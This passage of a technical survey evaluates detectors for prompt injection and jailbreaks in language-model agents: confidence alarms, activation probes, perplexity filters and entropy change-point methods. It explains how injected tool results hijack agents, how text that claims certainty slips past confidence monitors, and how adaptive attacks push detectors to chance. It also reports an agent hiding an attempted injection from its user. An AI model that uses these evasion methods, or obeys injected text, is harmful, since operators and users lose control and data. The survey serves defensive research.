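| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.4% | 98.4% | −0.164 | 0.345 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.2% | 99.7% | −0.129 | 0.136 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.0% | 100% | −0.063 | 0.210 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 95.2% | −0.055 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.9% | 98.6% | −0.047 | 0.194 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 92.4% | −0.208 | 0.373 |
| GLM-4-9B | 100% | 88.8% | −0.154 | 0.195 |
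| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 100% | −0.063 | 0.034 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.7% | 90.6% | −0.124 | 0.226 |

Taking the exponential of the log-probabilities gives typical token probabilities of 81% to 95%. These would look healthy on most dashboards, so they need to be compared with clean runs. Zhu and colleagues chart this comparison for three of the models. They report that hijacked runs showed significantly higher and more variable uncertainty than clean ones, which they describe as "latent hesitation".

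This is the best support so far for the idea that confidence falls during an attack. But Zhu and colleagues give no average confidence for the clean runs. They also report no AUROC or detection rate for confidence alone, in either the main text or the appendix, so an operator can't work out how many hijacked runs an alarm would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

The agents' written reasoning revealed less than their token probabilities. Zhu and colleagues searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should not" or "suspicious" and found them in only 4% to 9% of hijacked runs. With Qwen2.5-14B, about two-thirds of the hijacked runs contained no sign of hesitation, and in another 11% the agent described the attacker's request as part of its task.

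These models are also far easier to hijack than the commercial models in Gray Swan's contest, the weakest of which resisted more than nine attempts in ten. Six common defences didn't help much. On Qwen2.5-14B, the hijack rate was 97.4% with no defence and between 98.4% and 100% with each of the six, including one that used a language model as a judge. It is unclear whether a model that usually resists would be more or less uncertain when it does obey.

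### Whether the uncertainty comes before the harm

In 89% to 100% of hijacked runs, depending on the model, the agent made the attacker's call in the next step after reading the injection. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes a typical case, in which GPT-4o-mini looked up a calendar, found an injected instruction in the result and immediately sent an e-mail to the attacker's address without doing the user's task.

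To stop an injected instruction, a monitor has to score the resulting tool call after the model writes it and before the software runs it, so it can't rely on a trend over several steps. This is possible if the operator has token probabilities for tool calls, but the monitor will catch the attack only if confidence is low on that one call.

Zhu and colleagues' results are discouraging for early warning because hijacked and clean runs began with similar token probabilities and diverged as the task went on. The hijacked runs also took more turns to finish. If the agent obeys immediately and the probabilities diverge later, much of the extra uncertainty comes after the transfer, possibly because the agent then has to return to the user's task with an unrelated transaction in its history.

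The comparison doesn't settle the question. It appears to count turns from the start of the run rather than from the injection, so some of the early similarity may come from turns before the agent had read any injected text. The later gap is also hard to interpret because only long runs reach the later turns, and these may be more uncertain for other reasons, such as a difficult task. A better test would compare the attacker's call with a legitimate call to the same tool at the same point in the run.

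In the study, the agent's first action after the injection differed from the one expected in a clean run in only 8% to 48% of hijacked runs. With Gemma 3 12B, the attacker's call always came at the step right after the injection, yet that step differed from the expected action only 11% of the time. Most of the attacker's calls may therefore have resembled legitimate ones, such as a transfer to a different account, which could explain why they might not stand out.

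In that case, most tokens in the call are the same whether or not the agent has been hijacked, so averaging over all of them hides the few that differ. Even those few may not have low probabilities, because language models are good at copying text. Once the agent has started to write an address from the injected instruction, the rest is easy to predict. For the ticket agent, comparing the recipient with the customer's record would be a more direct check than scoring the call's tokens.

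### A direct test of a low-confidence alarm

*Ranked but Not Stopped* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports how many hijacks such an alarm catches on a simpler task. The systems tested read a news article and choose one of four topics, much as the ticket agent chooses one of four priorities. The attacker adds text that names a wrong topic. An answer counts as hijacked if the system chooses that topic but didn't choose it for the original article.

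The researchers tested gpt-6-luna, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash through commercial services and ran two other systems themselves (open-bosun and a classifier they call the NLI encoder). Every gpt-6-luna answer includes a probability for each allowed label, so an operator could monitor classification decisions without access to token log-probabilities.

They attacked each of 200 articles in 15 ways, using five kinds of injected text in three positions. Between 15% and 54% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the system. On four of the five systems, confidence was usually lower for a hijacked answer than for a normal one, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90. On open-bosun, which was hijacked most often, the AUROC was 0.55. Entropy and the gap between the two most likely topics did about as well as the highest probability.

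Despite those high AUROCs, the alarm missed most hijacks on two of the three commercial systems and half on the third. Yao and colleagues set the threshold on 100 separate articles so that the alarm would go off for at most 5% of normal ones. They then tested it on 200 new articles, using a plain injected note that presents the wrong topic as already verified and a version that also claims certainty.

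| System | Plain note: hijacked | Plain note: hijacks missed | Claim of certainty: hijacked | Claim of certainty: hijacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 60% | 67% | 99% | 99% |
| Kimi-K3 | 27% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 21% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

The AUROC is misleading here because most normal answers have a probability close to 1. In one example, gpt-6-luna classified a sports article as sport with a probability of 1.00. With the injected note, it chose world news at 0.80. That is lower than on most normal articles, so the hijack improves the AUROC. But a few normal articles are ambiguous, and the threshold has to lie below most of those, at a probability of 0.62 to 0.70, so the hijacked answer is not flagged.

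The ticket agent could have the same problem. Suppose it gives 90 of 100 normal tickets a confidence of 0.99 and the other ten, which are ambiguous, 0.60, while every hijacked ticket gets 0.80. A hijacked ticket has lower confidence than a normal one 90% of the time, for an AUROC of 0.90. But any threshold high enough to catch the hijacked tickets also flags the ten ambiguous ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%. If the operator allows a false-alarm rate of only 5%, the alarm catches no hijacked tickets.

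The exact miss rates for the plain note are uncertain, with 95% intervals that span 21% to 100% across the three systems. But four separate runs gave estimates between 42% and 76%, so the alarm likely catches some of these hijacks and misses many.

The result is much clearer for text that claims certainty. Yao and colleagues wrote this text by hand, without first testing it on any of the systems. It raised the success rate and got nearly every hijack past the alarm, yet the AUROC was still 0.70 to 0.79. An operator who saw only the AUROC would think the alarm was moderately useful, even though it caught almost nothing.

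They also used an automated search to find text that made each system assign high confidence to the attacker's topic. On open-bosun, this reduced the AUROC to 0.20. Hijacked answers now had higher confidence scores than normal ones, as in the third row of the two-action example, so a low-confidence alarm would have flagged normal articles first.

Asking again doesn't help much either. When the researchers gave a second commercial system an attacked article that claimed certainty, the system chose the attacker's topic 99% to 100% of the time. When they reworded the question and shuffled the options, the answer was the attacker's topic every time. A score based on agreement between repeated answers would probably have been high on these hijacks, because the injected text is present each time the model answers.

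The alarm's usefulness also depends on how difficult the normal task is. Yao and colleagues repeated the ranking test on two other tasks with weaker injected text than the claim of certainty:

| Task | Normal accuracy | AUROC of low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting entries into companies, athletes, animals and films | 96.5–100% | 0.81–1.00 |
| Sorting questions into four easily confused categories | 71–77.5% | 0.44–0.75 |

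Low confidence is a weaker sign of an attack when a system is already unsure about many normal inputs. The ticket agent, which gets about 80% of its tickets right, is closer to the harder task.

### Probes that read the model's activations

An operator running an open-weight model can examine the model's internal activations as well as its output probabilities. Zhu and colleagues trained probes to distinguish hijacked runs from clean ones, and read the activations either when the agent took in the tool result or when it wrote its next call.

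At the tool result, the probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 1.00 across the nine models and caught 86% to 100% of hijacked runs at a 5% false-alarm rate. Waiting for the call made detection worse on the three models where the researchers compared the two positions. With Qwen3-14B, for example, the share caught fell from 97% to 53%. So this signal, unlike the growing uncertainty over later turns, was available before the harm.

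But a probe can reach these figures without detecting obedience. Llama, GLM and Gemma obeyed every injection, so their clean runs can't have contained any injected text. On those models, a probe that detected only the injected text would score as well as one that detected obedience. Zhu and colleagues also trained and tested the probes on the same four kinds of attack, so the results are little evidence of how the probes would do on a new kind.

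A probe that detects injected text alerts the operator to every attempted attack, even if the agent resists, while one that detects obedience goes off when the agent is about to do harm. To tell which of these a probe detects, researchers need to test it on both failed and successful attacks.

### Five detectors on successful and failed injections

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, made this comparison with five detectors that read a model's internal state. Both work at Operant AI, a security company, but the methods come from other groups:

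- **PIShield** is a probe on the last token of the prompt, trained to separate prompts that contain an injection from those that don't.
- **Attention Tracker** measures how much the model draws on the outside content instead of its task when it starts to answer.
- **The exposure probe** reads the state just before the model answers, and was designed to show whether an agent's latest tool result contained an injection.
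- **Role Confusion** measures how closely the model's internal representation of the outside content resembles that of a system message, which normally comes from the operator.
- **J-lens** translates activations into words the model is inclined to produce, and looks for ones such as "injection" and "fraud".

Attention Tracker is the simplest to write down. A language model has many attention heads, components that determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier positions. The method selects the heads whose attention shifts most clearly under a set of sample attacks and computes:

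focus = attention to the task / (attention to the task + attention to outside content)

score = 1 − average focus over the selected heads

If the selected heads give the ticket agent's instructions an attention of 0.1 and the ticket 0.4, the focus is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. The method doesn't need any generated text, so the operator can block a response before the agent starts writing it.

Gupta and Tembey tested two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, on 2,000 attacks each and 1,000 harmless prompts with the same layout. Each prompt gave the model a task, such as summarising a support ticket, and a piece of outside content. A judge model read each response twice to decide whether the model had obeyed, and the researchers sent disagreements to a further round of judging. Qwen obeyed 800 of the attacks and Gemma 569. These are the AUROCs for telling each group of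 attacks from the harmless prompts:

| Detector | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, failed | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield was the best detector of failed attacks on both models, but on Qwen it was the worst at detecting successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection leaves a strong trace and is easy for the model to reject, while a subtler one leaves less of a trace but has more influence on the response. Attention Tracker did best on successful attacks, probably because a model has to draw on the injected text to follow it.

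Attention Tracker was better than PIShield at detecting the attacks on Gemma that worked. Over all the attacks, however, its AUROC was 0.707 and PIShield's was 0.935, mostly because failed attacks outnumbered successful ones by more than two to one. An operator choosing by the overall figure would therefore pick PIShield.

Some of the difference may come from how the researchers built the attacks. They replaced some failed attacks with rewritten versions that worked, adding to each a passage that presented the injected instruction as authoritative. These make up 234 of Gemma's 569 successful attacks, so a detector that reacts to the added passage would look better on successful attacks than it is. But on Qwen, only 53 of the 800 successful attacks were rewritten, and Attention Tracker did even better there.

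The test also has gaps that matter for an agent's operator. The models answered single prompts and had no tools. The attackers didn't try to evade the detectors, and Gupta and Tembey don't report a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, the measure on which the low-confidence alarm failed. They also adapted several of the methods to fit one prompt format, so the results don't rank the original versions. They didn't include a confidence score among the five detectors, so the study can't show how much better these detectors are than confidence on the same attacks.

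### Training a detector on obedience

If detecting injected text and detecting obedience are different problems, it makes sense to train a probe on the one the operator cares about. Gupta and Tembey cite *BASIS*, a six-model study that compares the two. A probe trained to detect injections did so perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.707 at telling successful attacks from failed ones. A probe trained on whether the attack succeeded averaged 0.953.

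*The Agent Knew* (2026) found an even larger difference with agents that call tools. It tested two open-weight models, gpt-oss and Gemma-4, on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals. One probe was trained to detect unauthorised actions using cases without injections, in which the agent exceeded its permissions in other ways. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it flagged only 7% of injected calls by gpt-oss and 9% of those by Gemma-4, compared with the 10% that random flagging would have caught.

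The agents' reasoning suggests this happened because they took the injected text for the user's own instruction. gpt-oss mentioned a reason for doubt before only 2% of the injected calls. The probe tracked whether the model represented an action as authorised, and the injection made the action look more authorised. An agent that mistakes the attacker's request for the user's has no conflict to resolve, so its confidence is also unlikely to drop.

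A second probe, trained on calls that followed an injection, flagged 88% to 89% of injected calls at the same false-alarm rate. It also separated them from calls in which the agent had read an injection but not followed it, with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.97. This is strong evidence that obedience to an injection can be detected from the agent's internal state, even when its reasoning shows no doubt. However, the operator needs examples of successful attacks to train such a probe, and attackers will keep inventing new ones.

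Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PVDetector*, avoid this requirement. Their method starts with about 30 pairs of requests, each consisting of one that the agent should answer and one outside its job. For a cooking assistant, the pair might be a question about baking a cake and one about recycling. The average difference between the activations gives a direction v in each layer of the model, and a new request gets the score

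score = (h · v) / ‖v‖

where h is the activation at its last token. In the later layers, attacks scored lower than plain off-topic requests but still well above legitimate ones, even when the attacks worked. Wang and colleagues report that the full method misses fewer than 1% of attacks.

The attacks were different, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the one for the probe that missed injected calls. Wang and colleagues studied users who try to talk an agent into answering something its instructions forbid, so the request conflicts with the agent's job. The banking agent's job includes making transfers and the ticket agent's includes sending e-mails, so an injected request for one more transfer or e-mail may not conflict with the agent's instructions. PVDetector could help the ticket agent's operator catch a customer's request for a poem, but it might do much worse with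 an injected request to forward an account summary.

### What a probe may have learned instead

High AUROCs for these probes also need checking, because a probe can score well by detecting something that merely accompanies the attacks in the test data. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examined the usual test for multi-turn agents, in which the probe must distinguish moments when an agent has just read injected text from other moments in the same attacked runs. The moments just after an injection tend to come at particular points in a run and after the agent has read a particular amount of text.

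A predictor that used only simple statistics about the conversation, such as position and length, reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98 on six agents. Most of this performance came from position. The probes published for this task had reached 0.93 to 0.98, so their scores alone don't show that the probes learned anything about injections. Run length had similarly made combinations of step confidences look better than they were.

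If the injections in the training data usually arrived in long tool results, a probe may learn to flag long tool results rather than injections. The ticket agent's operator would then get a false alarm whenever a customer pasted in a long error log.

Gupta and Tembey mention two further examples. In one, a probe scored almost perfectly on an agent that reads screens, but length, position or visual appearance could explain the score. In the other, probes did substantially worse on a dataset they hadn't been trained on. To reduce this problem, Gupta and Tembey gave every prompt in their own test the same layout, though the attacks and the harmless prompts could still have differed in length or wording.

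Detectors that read only the incoming text have the same weakness. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested one of them, PIGuard, which gave the highest possible attack score to a harmless message confirming a password change. With its threshold raised to keep false alarms at 1%, PIGuard missed almost every injected tool result. On BIPIA, an older and widely used test set, it caught nearly every injection at the same false-alarm rate.

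An operator comparing these detectors with a confidence score should therefore test all of them on the agent's own traffic at the same false-alarm rate. Because hijacks are rare, even a 5% false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than real ones. Most of the internal detectors also require access to the model's weights, so operators can't use them with commercial models such as GPT-6 Astra.

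### Injections the agent ignores

Most injection attempts fail, and an operator would like to know about those too. Refusals would be easy to spot, since the agent reports finding a suspicious instruction. But in *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that when an agent reads an injection and the attack fails, the agent is more likely to have ignored the instruction than refused it. GPT-5.4 refused about a third of these failed injections and ignored the rest. GPT-4o refused fewer than 1%, ignored 81%, and tried but failed to obey the remaining 18%.

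An agent that ignores an injection carries on with its task. In one run in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Claude Haiku was checking a system when it found an instruction to change someone's access rights. It didn't change them, but it reported in its final answer only that the audit was complete and no action was needed, so the user would not have known about the attempted attack.

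Confidence probably doesn't reveal injections the agent ignores either. If an ignored injection lowers the probability the ticket agent assigns to replying to the customer from 0.90 to 0.88, the drop is too small to detect in one run. Failed attacks on Qwen3.5-27B had low entropy, which is consistent with this, though the study didn't separate injections the model ignored from those it refused.

The internal detectors are more promising. PIShield detected failed attacks from the model's activations with AUROCs of 0.898 and 0.980. But Gupta and Tembey also grouped refused injections with ignored ones, so the signal might come mainly from the refusals. In that case, PIShield would be less useful for attempts that the operator can't already see.

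A model can also recognise an injection without defending against it. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) introduced the exposure probe. According to Gupta and Tembey, that study examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the probe had detected it. The model mentioned the risk but took no defensive action in 47% of them, and didn't discuss the risk at all in another 31%. An operator could use the probe's output to pause such a run instead of relying on the model to protect itself.

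Detecting failed attempts may be the most realistic form of early warning against injection. Every model in Gray Swan's contest resisted far more attempts than it obeyed. If an attacker practises on the operator's own agent, a detector that catches even half of the failed attempts would probably go off several times before the first success. The operator could then block the sender or require approval for outgoing e-mails. But an attacker who practises on another copy of the same model may need to send the operator's agent only one ticket.

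## Detecting jailbreaks and adversarial text from confidence and entropy

Researchers have tested perplexity and confidence on jailbreaks since 2023, far more often than on injections, but these tests are only indirect evidence about injection. A model that complies with a jailbreak goes against its training, and this conflict may make it less certain of its answer. An injected request to send one more e-mail may cause no such conflict, because sending e-mails is part of the ticket agent's job. A detector that relies on that uncertainty could therefore do well on jailbreaks and still miss the injection.

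Indirect injections also differ from most jailbreak tests, which put the hostile text in the user's message and look at a chat reply. An indirect injection arrives in a tool result and usually does its damage through a tool call. Detectors that react to strange text, whatever the model then does, are more likely to work on indirect injections too, but only when the injected text is strange, and it can be an ordinary English sentence.

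### Perplexity filters

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automatic search for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The strings it finds look like gibberish, so their perplexity is very high. Also in 2023, Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas, and separately Neel Jain and colleagues, studied filters that flag prompts with high perplexity. Some filters score the whole prompt, while others use windowed perplexity, which scores short stretches of tokens and keeps the highest result, so that a short strange string can be detected inside a long normal request. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* recounts that later attacks such as AutoDAN and AdvPrompter search for text that is fluent as well as effective. Language models give fluent text fairly high probabilities, so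 its perplexity is low, and a filter strict enough to stop it also stops ordinary prompts.

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, measured how far this weakens the filters. They tested perplexity on attacks against six open-weight models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the models:

| Attack | AUROC of perplexity |
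|---|---|
| GCG (gibberish) | 0.96–0.99 |
| AutoDAN (fluent text) | 0.70–0.82 |
| Hand-written prompts that compete with safety training | 0.49–0.53 |
| Cipher (requests in code, in a fixed format) | 0.01–0.03 |

In the last row, the attacks have lower perplexity than almost every harmless prompt because they share a fixed format and repeat the same examples. A filter that flags the prompts with the highest perplexity would flag nearly all the harmless ones before it flagged a single attack.

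A more recent test had similar results. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested windowed perplexity on twelve families of jailbreak and four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.60, depending on the model. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 12% to 25% of the attacks in an average family.

The averages don't show how well the perplexity filter did on one family of attacks. On three of the four models, windowed perplexity detected every attack that used a certain kind of optimised suffix (a string added to the end of the prompt), even at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Four detectors that use the models' internal state caught almost none of these attacks at that rate, although they did much better than perplexity on most other families. The suffix attacks all contained the same underlying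 request, so they are less varied than their number suggests. Even so, a perplexity filter takes little compute and can catch attacks that otherwise better detectors miss.

The threshold also has to be set on the kind of traffic the detector will monitor. Tehabsim and colleagues first set it on 200 prompts from a curated collection of instructions, aiming for 5% false alarms. On harmless prompts from real users, the rate was 12% to 17%. If the ticket agent's operator made the same mistake, staff who expected 20 false alarms in a day of 400 tickets would get 49 to 70.

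### First-token confidence

Chen and colleagues propose a detector that measures the model's confidence in its reply instead of the strangeness of the prompt. They call it Free Jailbreak Detection because it needs no extra model call. It works in four steps:

1. The operator adds a short instruction to the front of the user's prompt, such as "You are a good Assistant."
2. The model reads the combined prompt and computes a score for every token that could come first in its reply.
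3. The operator divides these scores by a temperature, converts them to probabilities and takes the highest.
4. If that probability is below a threshold, the operator treats the prompt as a jailbreak. Otherwise the model continues its reply as usual.

The third step uses this formula:

first-token confidence = e^(z₁/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …)

Here z₁ is the highest token score, z₂ onward are the other tokens' scores, and T is the temperature. The adjustment is useful for models such as Llama 2, which often give their first token a probability close to 1 whether or not the prompt is harmless. It affects only the detector's calculation, not the reply.

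Dividing a model's token scores by a temperature can change which of two prompts has the higher confidence. In an example from Chen and colleagues, one prompt gives three possible tokens the scores 10, 9 and 1, and another gives them 10, 8 and 8. At a temperature of 1, the highest probabilities are 73% for the first prompt and 79% for the second. At a temperature of 2, they are 62% and 58%, so the order reverses. The second prompt has two fairly strong alternatives instead of one, and a higher temperature gives both of them more weight. Chen and colleagues report that jailbreaks tend to produce this more even spread of alternatives, so a temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence more on jailbreaks than on ordinary prompts.

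The added instruction is meant to raise confidence on harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues measured how much each part of the input influenced the first token on Vicuna-7B, and found that the instruction had more influence when the prompt was harmless. They suggest that a jailbreak draws attention away from the instruction, so the model's confidence rises less or falls.

The method adds very little time. Llama 2 took 396 seconds to answer a set of prompts with the detector and 394 seconds without it. SmoothLLM, which runs ten altered copies of each prompt through the model, took 1,568 seconds.

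### When an attack raises confidence

The first figure in each table cell is the AUROC of first-token confidence with temperature scaling but no added instruction, and the second is the AUROC of the full method. A value below 0.5 means confidence tended to be higher on jailbreaks than on harmless prompts.

| Model | AutoDAN | GCG | Cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.89 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.99 |
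| Llama2-13B | 0.89 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.17 / 0.80 | 0.03 / 0.73 | 0.80 / 0.86 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.05 / 0.94 | 0.52 / 0.78 | 0.30 / 0.89 |
| Guanaco-7B | 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.49 / 0.83 |
| Guanaco-13B | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.47 / 0.82 |

Jailbreaks lowered first-token confidence on the Llama 2 models, as an alarm for falling confidence requires. But on Vicuna-13B, when each AutoDAN attack was paired with each harmless prompt, confidence was higher on the attack in 95% of pairs. The alarm would miss nearly all of these attacks, and almost all the prompts it flagged would be harmless.

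Chen and colleagues start from the idea that jailbreaks confuse a model and make it less confident, but they acknowledge that AutoDAN can make it more confident. This is probably because, as with the hijacked agents in the previous section, the model has little doubt about how to begin its reply when the attack clearly prevails.

The direction of the confidence shift also depends on the attack, so an operator can't fix the alarm by reversing it. On Vicuna-13B, first-token confidence had an AUROC of 0.05 for AutoDAN but 0.90 for AdvPrompter, another method that produces readable text. An alarm that flagged unusually high confidence would catch AutoDAN but miss AdvPrompter. Flagging both extremes would cover both attacks but cause more false alarms.

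The added instruction was mainly responsible for restoring the expected direction. For AutoDAN on Vicuna-7B, the AUROC was 0.16 with neither adjustment, 0.17 with temperature scaling alone, 0.79 with the instruction alone and 0.80 with both. But the instruction lowered the AUROC for AdvPrompter on Vicuna-13B from 0.90 to 0.72. Its effect also depended on its wording. Chen and colleagues tried four versions on Llama2-7B. All improved detection of AutoDAN, but three made detection of Cipher slightly worse than having no instruction.

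They also tried replacing the written instruction with a learned set of numbers, trained to make the model confident on harmless prompts and uncertain on jailbreaks. Training used half of the GCG and AutoDAN prompts. On AutoDAN, the AUROC rose to between 0.97 and 1.00 on the three 7-billion-parameter models. On Cipher, which wasn't in the training data, it was 0.88 to 0.99. Only an operator with access to the model's weights can use this version.

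Even the full method would produce many false alarms. At the thresholds Chen and colleagues report for AutoDAN, the method caught 93% of attacks on Llama2-7B and flagged 13% of harmless prompts. On Vicuna-7B, it caught 68% and flagged 23%. For the ticket agent, that would mean about 51 false alarms a day at the Llama2-7B rate and 91 at the Vicuna-7B rate.

Most of the models in these tests date from 2023. Chen and colleagues tested the newest, Llama3-8B, and the commercial model ChatGPT-3.5 using attacks built against other models. The full method had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.94 on Llama3-8B and 0.94 to 0.96 on ChatGPT-3.5. These results are encouraging, but both models are several generations old and answer without hidden reasoning, which can make the probabilities of a visible reply uninformative.

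The method would also need changes for an agent. If the ticket agent starts every output with the same opening bracket, its first-token confidence is always close to 1. The operator could instead look at the first token that involves a choice, such as the tool's name, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this. In their tests, averaging the confidence of up to ten opening tokens improved detection for some models and attacks but made it much worse for AutoDAN, so averaging isn't a safe substitute.

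An attacker who knows how the detector works and has the model's weights can reduce the detector's performance to chance. Attacks designed to evade the detector but developed on a different model were much less successful, and the AUROC stayed at 0.89 to 0.90. An operator who uses an open-weight model should therefore assume that a determined attacker can get past this check.

### Entropy while the model reads a prompt

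A language model also predicts the next token as it reads. At each position in a ticket, it assigns probabilities to what the customer might write next, and the entropy of those probabilities measures how uncertain the model is. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* introduces CPD Online, which applies CUSUM to these entropies to detect a lasting rise in uncertainty, or fall in confidence, within a single prompt.

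The baseline comes from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the operator puts before every user message. The detector takes the median entropy over the system prompt's tokens and a measure of spread based on the typical distance from that median. It then converts the entropy at each token of the user's message:

z = (entropy − system prompt's median) / system prompt's spread

CUSUM then adds up these values the way it would add up daily shortfalls. Suppose the median is 2.0 and the spread is 0.8. In a normal ticket, the entropies vary around 2.0 and the total keeps returning to zero. If an attacker's text averages 2.4, each token adds about 0.5, and the total reaches a threshold of 20 after about 40 tokens. The attacker's text begins roughly where the total was last at zero.

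This score is available before the model generates any text, so the operator can stop the run before the agent does any harm. But like the perplexity of a ticket, it measures uncertainty about the customer's words, not about the agent's next action.

The researchers tested CPD Online on six open-weight models. For each model, they used 1,012 jailbreaks with an optimised suffix, from GCG, AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and two other methods. They compared these with 1,012 harmless prompts, half from a multilingual set of questions and half from a general set of instructions. They chose harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the fluent attacks.

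The table also gives the F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67. Windowed perplexity uses the window length that worked best for each model.

| Model | Perplexity, AUROC | Windowed perplexity, AUROC | CPD Online, AUROC | Windowed perplexity, F1 | CPD Online, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
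| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Plain perplexity had to score close to 0.5 because the researchers matched the two groups on it. Windowed perplexity is the fairer comparison, and CPD Online was clearly better than it on both LLaMA-2 models and on Qwen2.5-14B. The gap was small or absent on the other three models.

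On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts that CPD Online flagged were attacks, and the rest were harmless. In every attack it flagged, the first alarm came inside the adversarial suffix. Windowed perplexity often flagged a window that straddled the start of the suffix, and only 17% to 46% of its alarms fell entirely inside it. An operator could use CPD Online's more precise location to remove the suspicious text and keep the user's question.

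These figures and the F1 score imply that CPD Online caught roughly 85% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the harmless prompts. At that rate, the ticket agent would have nearly 90 false alarms a day.

Prompt length may explain part of the result. The standard version of CPD Online subtracts no slack from its running total, so the total can build up by chance. If a prompt's entropies vary randomly around the baseline, the highest total roughly doubles when the prompt is four times as long. The attacks consist of a request plus a suffix, and the study describes matching the harmless prompts on perplexity but not on length. Where the alarm went off is some evidence that the suffix itself matters, but the suffix always came last, when the total had had the most time to grow. A customer who pastes in a long error log could therefore set off the alarm without any attack.

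Subtracting slack would reduce this problem, but it weakens detection. With a slack of 0.5, the textbook value for monitoring daily averages, CPD Online's F1 fell to 0.71 on Vicuna-7B and 0.70 on Vicuna-13B. Windowed perplexity scored 0.77 on both.

The gain also comes more from adding up small deviations, as CUSUM does, than from measuring entropy. On LLaMA-2-7B, the researchers replaced entropy with surprise, the negative log-probability of each token the user wrote, which is the quantity behind perplexity. Surprise had an AUROC of 0.92 with CUSUM and 0.78 with single-token thresholds, while entropy had 0.88 and 0.71. The researchers kept entropy because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline, but an operator who cares only about detection has reason to try surprise first.

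### New attack families and unusual prompts

Attackers keep developing new methods, so the researchers also tested CPD Online on attack families not used to set its threshold. They held out one family at a time, set the threshold using the others and the harmless prompts, and measured detection on the held-out family. They repeated this with pools of three, four and five families.

At the standard setting, CPD Online had average F1 scores of 0.49, 0.45 and 0.47, compared with 0.51, 0.47 and 0.48 for windowed perplexity, so it no longer had an advantage at a fixed threshold. The two detectors' AUROCs remained similar. A more sensitive setting gave CPD Online a small lead in F1, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. The comparison somewhat favored the perplexity detector, because the researchers used its best window for each held-out family.

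These F1 scores are much lower than the earlier ones partly because each test had only 100 to 312 attacks and the same 1,012 harmless prompts, so false alarms lowered the scores more. Attacks would make up an even smaller share of an operator's traffic, by a wide margin. The scores suggest that CPD Online can rank new attacks fairly well, but that a threshold chosen on known attacks may not work well for new ones.

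CPD Online has a clearer advantage over windowed perplexity when harmless prompts are unusual. In a separate test on LLaMA-2-7B, the researchers chose harmless prompts with perplexities about three times those of the fluent attacks. Windowed perplexity's AUROC dropped to 0.67, and at the threshold with its best F1 score, it flagged 99% of harmless prompts. CPD Online had an AUROC of 0.90, caught 84% of attacks and flagged 18% of harmless prompts. The researchers chose new thresholds for this test, so operators can't expect an old threshold to work as well if their traffic suddenly becomes more unusual.

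With false-alarm rates this high, CPD Online is more useful for deciding which prompts need a second check than for blocking them. The researchers tested this use with Llama Guard, a safety classifier that requires an extra model call per prompt, on a stream of 17,297 prompts that included 724 attacks. Llama Guard caught 85% of the attacks when it checked every prompt. When it checked only the prompts that CPD Online flagged, it caught 82% with 42% fewer calls. The researchers chose the threshold for flagging prompts after comparing results at many thresholds, so the reduction in calls may be smaller on new traffic.

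These results don't show how well CPD Online detects injections, because the study covers only optimised suffixes at the end of a user's message and leaves text from tools and retrieved documents to future work. An agent's context constantly switches between e-mails, tables, code and error messages, and each switch could change the entropy even without an attack, while a plainly worded injection might not change it at all.

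### Refusals and average confidence

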